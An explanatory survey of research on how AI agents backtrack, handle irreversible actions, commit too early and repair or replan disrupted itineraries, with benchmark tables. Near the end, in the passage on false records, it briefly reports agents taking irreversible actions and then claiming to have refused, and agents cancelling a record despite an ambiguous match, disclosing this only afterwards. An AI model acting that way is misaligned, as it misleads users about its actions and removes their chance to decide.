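Success at puzzles is only loosely related to success at planning trips, so a low puzzle score doesn't rule an agent out as a planner. Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in April 2026, but a month earlier, at maximum effort, it had produced fully valid plans for 61.5% of DeepPlanning's trips. Planning a trip rarely takes as many guesses as solving a Sudoku chosen for its difficulty, and an agent that makes sensible early choices may never reach a dead end.

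A high score doesn't guarantee a good planner either, because puzzles don't test whether an agent can decide when to search for more options. In Sudoku, every cell has nine possible digits, so a searcher can know that it has covered them all. An agent that gathers its own options, like the one that had found only the 10:00 museum slot, also has to decide when to look for more.

An agent also can't rely on its earlier rejections as much as someone solving a number puzzle can. In the puzzle, a digit correctly ruled out from the printed clues stays ruled out. An agent's reason for rejecting an option can stop being true, for example when it finds a newer page with a lower hotel price. Dependency-directed programs recorded these reasons, but a model whose only record is its own long text has to find the reason again among everything else it has read.

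Trying alternatives also takes such an agent more work. A model solving a Sudoku in its reasoning can try a digit and drop it in a few words, but an agent that switches to a different city may have to look up trains, hotels and opening hours again. Each result takes up space that the agent also needs for remembering. Zhen and colleagues' agents had 15 rounds and 32,000 tokens in total, including the pages they read. Under limits like these, an agent can't try every alternative, so it matters more that it finds the right decision to change at the first attempt.

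## What happens when an agent acts before its plan is settled?

An agent that drops the 10:00 museum slot from a draft itinerary loses only the work it put into the draft. If the agent has already bought the ticket, it also has to cancel the ticket, and the museum may charge a fee or refuse a refund. Backtracking then requires an action in the outside world to undo the earlier step, and sometimes no action can undo it.

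### What an agent can take back

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's context from the world it acts on. The context is the text that holds the agent's plans, beliefs and search results, and software can always restore an earlier version by deleting everything added since. Whether the world can be restored depends on what the agent did to it.

| Kind of action | What undoing it takes | Examples |
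|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing | Reading a file, looking up entry times |
| Reversible | An inverse action that restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No action works, or the cost is prohibitive | A settled payment, or deleting the only copy of some data |

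These boundaries depend on the setting. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, and a cancellation fee may rise as the travel date approaches. *POLAR* (2026) therefore scores each action by its degree of reversibility.

Better planning can stop an agent from buying the wrong ticket, or delay the purchase until the rest of the plan fits, but it can't remove the cancellation fee once the agent has bought the ticket. Zhai and colleagues point out that developers can also lower these costs by changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel. Some systems, such as SagaLLM, prepare compensating actions before the work starts.

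Zhai and colleagues also give a rule for how far an agent should backtrack when a user changes the request partway through. The agent returns to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. Returning to a later point would leave the conflict in place, and returning to an earlier one would discard work unnecessarily. They tested the rule mainly on DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, with simulated tools for tasks such as arranging a trip. The results were about as good as those from restarting, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

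The rule finds the best place to cut the sequence of actions, but this is not always the best repair, because the procedure undoes every action after the cut that it can, even those that don't conflict with the new request. For example, the agent would cancel a window seat that the traveller reserved after buying the museum ticket, whereas a planner that records dependencies, as in dependency-directed backtracking, could keep it.

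### Planning first or acting step by step

An agent that finishes its plan before it changes anything can avoid many of these problems. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) describes the usual trade-off. A fixed sequence of actions is simpler to run but hard to correct midway, while an agent that decides step by step can use each result to choose its next action.

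*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same 50 tasks. Each task has a model written in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The model defines when each action is possible and what it changes, so a program can check every step. The language models receive only a description in ordinary English.

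The tasks come from five domains, each with eight solvable and two unsolvable tasks. Three are standard: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms with a two-handed robot, and delivering packages by truck and plane. The researchers designed the other two, which involve assigning traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. The shortest solutions take between 2 and 63 actions.

In one of the server tasks, two servers each handle one batch of traffic and a third batch is waiting. The goal is to have all three batches on the first server and the second server switched off. The shortest plan has four steps:

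1. Take the batch off the second server.
2. Assign it to the first server.
3. Assign the waiting batch to the first server.
4. Switch off the second server.

The rules forbid switching off a server that still has traffic, so the last step would be invalid if it came first.

When planning first, the model reads the whole task and either writes a complete plan or declares that none exists. When acting step by step, it works as an agent with several tools. One tool carries out a single action, and the others only return information, such as the current state or the rules for an action. The episode ends in failure if the agent attempts an action whose conditions don't hold, because such an action could be unsafe, illegal or impossible in a real deployment. A call that names an unknown object only returns an error message.

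The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, in versions from July and August 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Flash, from around the start of 2025. The OpenAI models were more than two years old when the study appeared in October 2026. The researchers left out reasoning models because the prompts and agent designs they wanted to test came from work on models without built-in reasoning. They ran each of the six prompts and three agent designs with all four models on 50 tasks, for a total of 1,800 episodes. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each combination solved.

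| Method | What the model does | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning first** | | | | | |
| Direct | Writes the plan immediately | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step, then writes the plan | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Lists subgoals first | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Step-Back | Lists general constraints first | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
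| Self-Refine | Checks its draft for wrong names and formatting, then revises | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts | Extends and scores several partial plans | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| **Acting step by step** | | | | | |
| ReAct | Alternates between reasoning and tool calls | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflexion | Also writes itself a lesson after each malformed call | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
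| Critic | Also has a second call to the same model review each action | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

GPT-4o had the best scores, solving 78% of the tasks when planning first and 40% when acting with ReAct. Part of this difference comes from how much the model reasoned before committing to anything. GPT-4o scored 78% with a prompt that had it reason at length first, and 57.5% when it wrote the plan immediately, which is 17.5 points above its ReAct score. The other three models scored 5 to 12.5 points lower with ReAct than when they wrote the plan immediately.

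Acting also cost more, averaging 3.1 cents per episode compared with 0.7 cents for planning first. With 40 tasks and a single run of each, the study could detect only large differences between methods. None of the gains from better prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Why acting should not have done worse

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an acting agent can always do at least as well as a planner that uses the same model. The proof describes how to build such an agent.

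1. The agent makes four information calls, which return an overview, a list of objects, the rules for every action and the current state. Together, these determine the task completely.
2. It works out a full plan internally, exactly as the planner would.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time, then declares the task finished. If the planner finds that no plan exists, the agent declares that instead.

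These tasks are deterministic, so a plan that is valid on paper also works when the agent carries it out. A plan of *L* actions uses 4 + *L* + 1 calls. On solvable tasks, the agent may make up to 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater. The four-step server plan needs 9 of the 20 calls allowed, and the shortest plan for the longest task needs 68 of 189. Every successful plan in the study fitted within the limit.

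If an agent does worse than the planner, the cause must be how the software presents the task to the model, what the agent looks up, or when it commits to an action, rather than the environment.

The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Episodes averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 checks, and in 58% of the episodes with at least one action, the agent never checked. Invalid actions ended about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks.

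However, too little checking doesn't explain the gap, because the planners couldn't check anything. The researchers think it more likely that the agents committed to actions one at a time before they had a complete plan. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the agents to propose a single action each turn. The study didn't test an agent that had to write a full plan before its first action, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from committing early.

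Adding a reviewing model in the Critic design did not help either. Invalid actions ended 66% of Critic episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for ReAct. The reviewing model saw only the history that the acting model saw and could not look up the state. Its rejections also used up calls, so 15% of Critic episodes ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

Ending the episode at the first invalid action removes much of the advantage of acting, because the agent can't learn from the mistake. *SIMMER*'s simulated kitchen reported impossible actions and let the agent continue, and a GPT-5.4 agent corrected nearly all of them. Stopping at the first invalid action suits a hospital or a payment system better than a website that rejects an invalid booking.

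The models did poorly on the unsolvable tasks, and acting made little difference. Each was a solvable task made impossible by a small change, such as removing the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised that the task was impossible in 22 of 240 cases when planning first and 10 of 120 when acting, or 8.9% overall. Thirteen of those 32 cases came from one task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. The models called a solvable task impossible in only 1 of 1,440 episodes.

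When the acting agents failed to recognise that a task was unsolvable, the task ended with an invalid action about nine times in ten. An agent that makes this mistake may therefore change things before it fails. The low recognition rate is a poor guide to current models, which did far better on the impossible problems in *BANGLAPLAN*, although *BANGLAPLAN* is a different kind of test.

### Settling on a conclusion too early

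An agent can also commit to a choice without changing anything outside its context. If it decides early that a question is about one person rather than another, every later search may depend on that decision. Premature commitment means making such a choice before gathering or using evidence that would have changed it.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of settling inside the model. They ran an agent ten times on each question, with some randomness so that the runs could differ. At a chosen step, they recorded the hidden state, a long list of numbers that one layer of the network computes as the model processes the text. They then compared the lists from every pair of runs. For *n* runs with hidden states **h**₁ to **h**ₙ,

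similarity = average of cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ) over all pairs *i* < *j*.

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Mehta and Datta call high similarity across runs "representational commitment".

The main test used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, where an agent searches for documents and combines facts from them. Variation between runs was measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. Questions whose runs had more similar hidden states at the fourth step showed less variation, with a correlation of −0.35. Two other models showed the same pattern, and the correlation for Llama reached −0.83 on another set of questions.

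The measure shows that repeated runs have reached similar hidden states, which tends to go with similar behaviour, but it doesn't show why. Runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and take similar paths, and document similarity predicted variation better than hidden states did (−0.63). The link with hidden states disappeared when the researchers controlled for the full text of the documents. It was also absent on hard questions, where the correlation was −0.02.

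The measure also doesn't show whether a conclusion is right. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 for those where it usually gave the same wrong answer. Ten runs that all chose the museum's 10:00 slot could look just as settled as ten that all chose 13:30. Because the method compares separate runs, it also can't show whether a single run ignored evidence that should have changed its conclusion, so it can detect commitment but can't establish that the commitment was premature.

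The measure may still help decide where to direct more effort. With only three partial runs per question, a simple classifier could predict fairly well which questions would produce variable behaviour. Those questions could get extra searches or human review, but answers from stable runs would still need a separate check.

Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, and 15% less than the ordinary agent's, though the second difference was not statistically reliable. Accuracy did not improve. It was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it.

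### Blocking and withdrawing commitments

DEEPREWIND, the system that records which claims, plans and draft passages depend on each other, tries both to prevent premature commitments and to repair them. Before the research agent accepts a conclusion, a language model predicts four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- *κ*, how far the conclusion would narrow the competing answers;
- *λ*, how much contrary evidence it would set aside;
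- *γ*, how much later work would need redoing if it proved wrong;
- *t*, how likely further research is to expose a mistake.

The system combines them into a risk score:

risk = (*κ* + *λ* + *γ*) / 3 × (1 − *t*).

If the risk is above 0.35, the agent has to leave the question open. A high value of *t* lowers the risk because the agent would probably discover the mistake. When the model gives no value for *t*, the system uses 0.5, so it blocks a conclusion only if the other three values average more than 0.7. The system also blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides.

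In one example, the agent is about to conclude that renewables with storage should be the default for low-carbon electricity grids, and it has already begun a draft that relies on this answer. The system rates the answer 62% plausible, against 38% for a mix that includes nuclear power. It postpones the conclusion and has the agent search for evidence on reliability in extreme weather. If the agent had already accepted the conclusion and strong contrary evidence had arrived, the system would have withdrawn the conclusion and marked the draft as stale.

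Abaskohi and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately, with GPT-4o as the agent. In the table, recall is the share of a task's reference findings that appeared in the agent's report, measured on one of the two benchmarks.

| Version | Accepted commitments that later evidence overturned | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Withdrawal only | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Blocking only | 14.5% | 19.0% |
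| Both | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Blocking accounts for nearly all of the drop in overturned commitments. But the first column understates the value of withdrawal, because it counts a commitment as overturned even if the system later withdraws it. Recall is a fairer measure, and withdrawal alone raised it by 1.6 points.

An agent could lower the share of overturned commitments by committing to less. The rise in recall suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since the reports also contained more of the expected findings. The measure also relies on the system's own estimates of how strongly each piece of evidence contradicts a claim. If the system misses a contradiction, it won't withdraw the claim, and the measure won't count the commitment as overturned.

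In some failed runs, Abaskohi and colleagues found that the model had apparently underestimated the later effects of its conclusions. In others, the agent committed too early because of a reliable but incomplete source. Missing or wrong links in the graph also left some withdrawals incomplete. The thresholds were set by hand, and the system covers only the agent's research, so it can withdraw the belief that the museum visit should be at 10:00 but can't cancel the ticket.

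### Correcting the record but not the world

Long-running agents accumulate a history of their own mistakes. Software often shortens or tidies this history to save space or avoid misleading the model. But the record of a mistake may be the agent's only sign that something in the world needs repair.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's history disagrees with the state of its environment. In their first experiment, an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly plan, by finding the right meal or venue for each slot. They took 319 moments at which an agent had stored a wrong value, left that value in place, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each of four versions of the agent's history. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong slots that held the right value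 at the end.

| History that the model received | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, including the mistake | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten to show the agent storing the right value | 43.7% |

The last two versions both contain the right value, but rewriting the history produced worse results than leaving the mistake visible. The model may have treated the slot as finished and not returned to it. This can't fully explain the loss, because most of it was in other slots, and the researchers have no explanation for that part.

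The helpful note required the right value, which software that tidies a history often won't have. The two versions also differed in their apparent source as well as their truth, since the note came as a message from the user and the rewritten action appeared to be the agent's own. The experiment therefore shows that a false record can do harm, but not that its falsehood was the only cause.

In the main experiment, the mistake was rewritten rather than deleted. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a separate study of much smaller models in which agents were most likely to repeat a failed call when the record of the failure was missing.

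Their second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps backed by a database. The researchers stopped an agent just after it changed some data, then varied whether the database kept the change and whether the receipt (the tool's reply to the agent) reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the following percentages of tasks.

| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
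|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

In both rows, the models did better with the true receipt. Six of the eight models eventually tested clearly showed the same dependence on whether the receipt matched the database. A false failure receipt can also lead to duplicates. In tasks where the original action had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. The failure message stated that no data had changed, so its wording may account for some of the effect.

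Such disagreements can arise without anyone editing the history. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees an error for an action that succeeded. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *UndoBench*, using business tasks such as renewing a subscription. Under normal conditions, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

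Repeating the call produced a duplicate action in 53% of trials. The software around the model made these repeats automatically, so the duplicates are weak evidence about the models' own judgement. Attaching a unique label to each request, so that the server could recognise a repeat, worked better. This prevented every duplicate on the three services that supported such labels, and every task there succeeded, but it gave no protection on services that ignored the labels.

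What an agent tells the user can also be false or come too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused the task. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents irreversibly cancelled one record when another also matched the request. In one setting, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation, when the user could no longer choose between the two records.

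### Going back in both

An agent that tries a different plan therefore needs a suitable starting state in its environment as well as in its context. *Planarian* (2026) argues this for agents working on computers, where files or installed packages left over from one plan can interfere with the next. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, and keeps a memory of what earlier attempts revealed. Without that memory, the agent could repeat the same mistake after returning to the same point.

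Sometimes the main benefit of rolling back is clearing the context. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent kept trying to open a spreadsheet with programs that the computer didn't have. These attempts left nothing in the environment to repair. The system removed four dead ends from the agent's context, kept a note that the programs might be unavailable, and started again with a different approach.

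*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. Methods for undoing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, were the rarest. A developer can restore a test computer from a snapshot, but not a museum's booking system. To undo a booking, the agent has to use whatever cancellation option the museum offers.

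## When a plan breaks, how well do agents revise it?

A plan that is valid when an agent finishes it can fail later because an airline cancels a flight or a museum changes its hours. Suppose the traveller on the day trip plans to visit the gallery at 9:00, have lunch at 12:00 and visit the museum at 13:30, and has reserved a window seat on the train. The museum then replaces its 13:30 entry with one at 11:00.

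The smallest response is to edit the broken item by moving the museum visit to 11:00. But that visit lasts until 13:00 and runs into lunch. A wider repair also moves lunch to 13:30 and leaves the gallery and the window seat alone. Replanning means solving the whole day again without trying to keep the old plan. Here the agent would get the same three times, because no others work, but it might reserve a different seat. If the museum had cancelled the 13:30 entry without offering another, no plan would work, and the agent should abandon the task and ask the traveller what to give up.

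A revision should make the plan valid again and keep the parts that still work. These aims conflict because an agent that can change more of the plan is more likely to find a valid one, but it also disrupts more bookings that people may already rely on.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, tested 18 models on 153 travel-planning conversations in which needs or conditions change from one message to the next. They scored separately whether the revised itinerary does what the latest message requires and whether it still meets the earlier requirements. The models often failed to keep meeting earlier requirements. Gemma-4-31B was best at meeting new requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at preserving old ones.

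### Measuring how much a revision keeps

Planning researchers call the similarity between an old plan and its replacement stability, a term that *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) credits to Fox and colleagues (2006). For travel, *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures after dividing an itinerary into slots. Each slot holds one commitment, such as the flight on a route, the hotel in a city or the set of attractions for a day.

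- Edit distance is the number of commitments that differ between the old itinerary and the new one.
- Preservation rate is the share of the old itinerary's slots whose contents stay the same.

If the day trip has four slots (gallery, lunch, museum and seat), the wider repair changes two of them, so its edit distance is two and its preservation rate is 50%. A new plan that also changes the seat has an edit distance of three and a preservation rate of 25%.

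The number of edits can differ from the number of slots changed. For a day's attractions, the researchers count edits as the number removed or the number added, whichever is larger. Replacing two attractions on the same day therefore counts as two edits but changes only one slot.

### Revising 700 disrupted trips

Yuan and colleagues took accepted itineraries from a travel benchmark called TREK and made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. They removed one item in 500 cases, 375 of which had a valid revision. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on the removed hotel, so the right response was to report that no valid plan existed. Another 200 cases had two or three simultaneous disruptions, and all of these had a solution.

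The researchers compared three methods. In full replanning, a language model reads the request once and extracts the requirements, and a solver searches for a new itinerary without using the old one. IPyHOPPER is a classical repair program that uses no language model. In direct editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the old itinerary. The researchers ran both full replanning and direct editing with Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

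The results for single disruptions are below. Edits and preservation are averages over successful repairs only.

| Method | Model | Overall success | Solvable trips repaired | Impossible trips recognised | Edits | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini | 97.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek | 84.6% | 90.1% | 68.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Full replanning | Qwen | 91.0% | 88.5% | 98.4% | 6.6 | 65% |
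| IPyHOPPER | None | 96.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Direct editing | Gemini | 87.8% | 83.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Direct editing | DeepSeek | 88.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 1.0 | 92% |
| Direct editing | Qwen | 67.0% | 73.3% | 48.0% | 1.0 | 92% |

Full replanning with Gemini succeeded in 485 cases and IPyHOPPER in 484, but replanning changed more than six items where one was enough. On the 346 solvable trips that both methods repaired, replanning averaged 6.8 edits and IPyHOPPER one, so the extra edits weren't due to replanning succeeding on harder trips. The solver wasn't instructed to stay close to the old itinerary, so it treated the old hotel the same as any other that fitted.

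Direct editing kept as much of the plan as IPyHOPPER but failed more often. This may be partly because the language model was limited to one more round of editing than there were disruptions. Direct editing also used far more tokens than full replanning, averaging about 19,000 to 24,000 per trip compared with roughly 900 to 1,400.

### How the classical program widens a repair

IPyHOPPER can widen a repair because it stores a plan as a tree, in which high-level tasks split into smaller ones, down to individual actions. The day trip might split into "see the gallery" and "have lunch and see the museum", and the second of these into lunch and the museum visit.

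1. It finds the action that can no longer happen and goes to the task directly above it.
2. It tries other ways of carrying out that task, starting from the current state.
3. If they all fail, it moves up to the next higher task and tries other ways of doing that.
4. When one works, it simulates the rest of the plan. If a later action now fails, it starts another repair there.
5. It stops when the simulation reaches the end, or when it has run out of options at the top of the tree.

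When the museum moves its entry to 11:00, the program first looks for another way to see the museum after lunch, but there isn't one. It moves up to "have lunch and see the museum" and tries the reverse order, which works. If the traveller had booked the gallery for 10:00 instead of 9:00, the reverse order would fail too, because the gallery visit would end at 11:30. The program would then have to move up again and reconsider the whole day.

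IPyHOPPER uses chronological backtracking on a tree. A related program, SHOPFIXER, records which actions depend on which and uses backjumping. Zaidins and colleagues compared the two on three standard planning domains. IPyHOPPER's simpler method could be faster on small problems because it has little overhead, while SHOPFIXER's records helped on larger ones by narrowing the search.

In the trips with several disruptions, Yuan and colleagues found the following. The middle columns give the number of trips repaired out of 50.

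| Method | Model | Overall success | Flight and hotel | Flight and attraction | Hotel and attraction | All three | Edits | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini | 93.0% | 47 | 44 | 49 | 46 | 9.1 | 57% |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek | 85.5% | 41 | 42 | 48 | 40 | 9.1 | 57% |
| Full replanning | Qwen | 84.0% | 41 | 41 | 46 | 40 | 9.0 | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER | None | 89.0% | 47 | 41 | 49 | 41 | 2.2 | 87% |
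| Direct editing | Gemini | 67.0% | 46 | 36 | 33 | 19 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Direct editing | DeepSeek | 75.5% | 37 | 46 | 36 | 32 | 2.2 | 87% |
| Direct editing | Qwen | 67.0% | 31 | 37 | 42 | 24 | 2.2 | 86% |

Direct editing's performance fell the most as the number of disruptions increased, and with Gemini it repaired only 19 of the 50 trips with three disruptions. The groups contain different itineraries, so the number of disruptions may not be the only reason for the decline.

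IPyHOPPER repaired 178 trips, eight fewer than full replanning with Gemini. It usually took about two seconds, but 12 of its 22 failures were timeouts at the 300-second limit.

The edit counts suggest that few of these trips needed a wide repair. IPyHOPPER repaired 137 trips with two disruptions and 41 with three. Replacing only the broken items would average (137 × 2 + 41 × 3) / 178 = 2.230 edits per trip, which is exactly the published average. The same calculation reproduces the averages for direct editing with all three models. So the successful repairs replaced only the unavailable items. They may still have moved a visit to another hour on the same day, which does not count as an edit.

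For IPyHOPPER, this is partly because the researchers had it look for replacements only for the disrupted items. But it also means that at least 178 of the 200 trips could be repaired by replacing those items alone. The museum example, where a new entry time forces lunch to move, is more tightly coupled. These results are therefore good evidence about replacing unavailable bookings, but weaker evidence about conflicts that spread through a plan.

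Repair and replanning also failed on mostly different trips. Of the 200 trips with several disruptions, IPyHOPPER and full replanning with Gemini both succeeded on the same 167, and replanning also succeeded on 19 of the 22 that IPyHOPPER missed. A system that tried repair first and replanned only if that failed could have solved 197 of the 200, while preserving most of the plan in most cases. It would need a reliable check for when the repair had failed.

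### Noticing that something has broken

All three methods received a list of the unavailable items. An agent at work often has to discover the problem itself.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested this with 400 tasks that require a series of tool calls. They made one or more tools fail. The failures were either visible, such as an error message, or hidden, such as a well-formed reply with a wrong value. Some were temporary, and repeating the call would work. Others were permanent, and the agent had to find another tool or, if there was none, stop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned the agent that tools might fail.

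| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet, alerted | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Visible, temporary | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Hidden, temporary | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Hidden, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

With the ordinary prompt, both models completed fewer than one in ten tasks with a hidden failure. The alert raised the completion rate several-fold without giving the agents any new tools, so much of their difficulty came from trusting wrong results rather than from finding a way around them. Even with the alert, they did much worse on tasks with hidden failures than on tasks without them.

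### Constraints that come to light one at a time

A plan can also break because the agent learns of a constraint that existed all along. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks. At medium difficulty, each task averages about 20 hidden limits on the available tools and 22 hidden user preferences. The agent learns of a constraint only by proposing a plan that violates it.

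For example, an agent asked to remove the wrinkles from a suit may suggest ironing it and learn that there is no iron at home. It may then suggest another hot tool and learn that the user is worried about high heat. The exchange ends when a plan meets every constraint, after 20 turns, or when the agent goes two turns in a row without running into a new constraint, which usually means it is repeating old violations.

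Language models judge the plans. The valid-plan rate is the share of tasks that end with every constraint met. To count towards accuracy, a plan must also score at least 4 out of 5 on each of several quality measures, including whether it would work, is physically plausible and is safe. The last column below is accuracy divided by the valid-plan rate.

| Model, June 2026 | Accuracy | Valid-plan rate | Valid plans that were good enough |
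|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 89.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.9% | 85.3% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 90.2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.5% | 77.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5% | 91.2% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.3% | 83.7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.9% | 80.1% | 22% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten models at meeting constraints, but most of its valid plans fell short on quality. Accuracy depends heavily on the pass mark for quality. If 3 out of 5 were enough, Gemini's accuracy would be 68.7% and GPT-5's would be 84.7%.

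Models sometimes violated constraints they had already learned about, so at every turn Liu and colleagues gave the agent a list of all the constraints revealed so far. In a test of four models, the valid-plan rate typically rose by 5–15%, but accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four.

The table helps explain why. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had met the constraints in every task and the quality of its plans had stayed the same, its accuracy would have risen only from 34.5% to about 38%. A list can remind the agent that it can't use an iron or anything hot, but the agent still has to think of another way to remove wrinkles. The plans generally became less effective and less plausible as constraints accumulated.

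The researchers also gave models feedback on quality. When a model produced a valid but weak plan, they told it which measures the plan had failed and had it revise the plan for up to six more turns. Accuracy rose by around 10%, but the valid-plan rate fell by roughly 20% for the two proprietary models and 40% for the two open ones, because the revisions broke constraints that the earlier plans had met. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models prioritize the newest feedback. The same weakness appeared in *Trip+*, where models lost earlier requirements while handling new ones.

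Agents had more trouble with preferences than with missing tools. One likely reason is that a preference such as avoiding high heat rules out many tools, while a missing iron rules out only one. That makes preferences more like global constraints, although the benchmark has no budgets or timetables that tie separate decisions together.

### Replanning after exploring

An agent that fails partway through a task has usually learned something about its surroundings, so a new plan may suit them better than the original. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* with 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store.

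The agent writes a list of subgoals, then tries to achieve each one by clicking, typing and opening pages. A language model checks whether the agent has succeeded. If a subgoal still fails after several attempts, the agent may revise its plan once. It first decides whether the old plan is worth saving. If so, it continues from the last successful subgoal, and if not, it writes a new plan.

With OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, the agent completed substantially more subgoals and whole tasks after replanning, but its plans became less similar to the reference plans that the researchers had prepared from human annotations. The share of reference steps with an exact match in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% when the agent planned in ordinary English, and from 67.7% to 59.0% when it used PDDL, a formal planning language.

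The researchers conclude that exploring a website helps the agent make plans that are easier to carry out. This is plausible, because a plan made before seeing the site may rely on a menu or filter that doesn't exist, which is a form of premature commitment. But replanning also gave the agent a second attempt, and the comparison doesn't show how much the agent would have gained by retrying the old plan.

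The poorer match with human plans may also be partly an artefact of the comparison. An agent that chose to save its old plan had to list only the remaining steps. Unless the researchers added the completed steps back before comparing the plans, those steps would count as missing. The share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans did rise, from 2.2% to 14.5%.

Better plans help little if the agent can't carry them out. Even with the human plans, GPT-5 Nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks. It clicked the wrong elements, opened pages that didn't exist and repeated actions that had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash was worse at carrying out plans and gained very little from replanning.

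### When to repair, replan or give up

Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan takes as much computation as planning from scratch, and that changing the old plan as little as possible can take more. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) treats the choice as a cost-benefit calculation.

The theory starts from the number of actions still to come, *n*, and the way they depend on each other. When some actions become impossible, every later action that depended on them may fail too. The depth of the damage, *d*, is the share of the remaining actions that are either broken or dependent on a broken one. The agent then compares three values:

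repair = *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᴿ(*d*) − σ δᴿ(*d*) *n*

replan = *V* − *c*ᴾ − σ δᴾ *n*

abandon = *W*

*V* is the value of the best plan still available, and *W* is the value of stopping, for example by handing the task to a person. Δ is how much worse a repaired plan is than the best one. The two *c* terms are the penalties for the computation used in the revision, and the two δ terms are the share of the plan that the revision changes. The stability price, σ, is the penalty per changed action for disrupting people or other agents who were relying on the old plan.

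Tewari assumes that as the damage to a plan gets deeper, a repair takes more work, produces a worse plan and changes more actions. The work of replanning doesn't depend on the damage. A repair never changes more of the plan than replanning would, and repairing a completely destroyed plan is no better than starting again, apart from the stability penalty.

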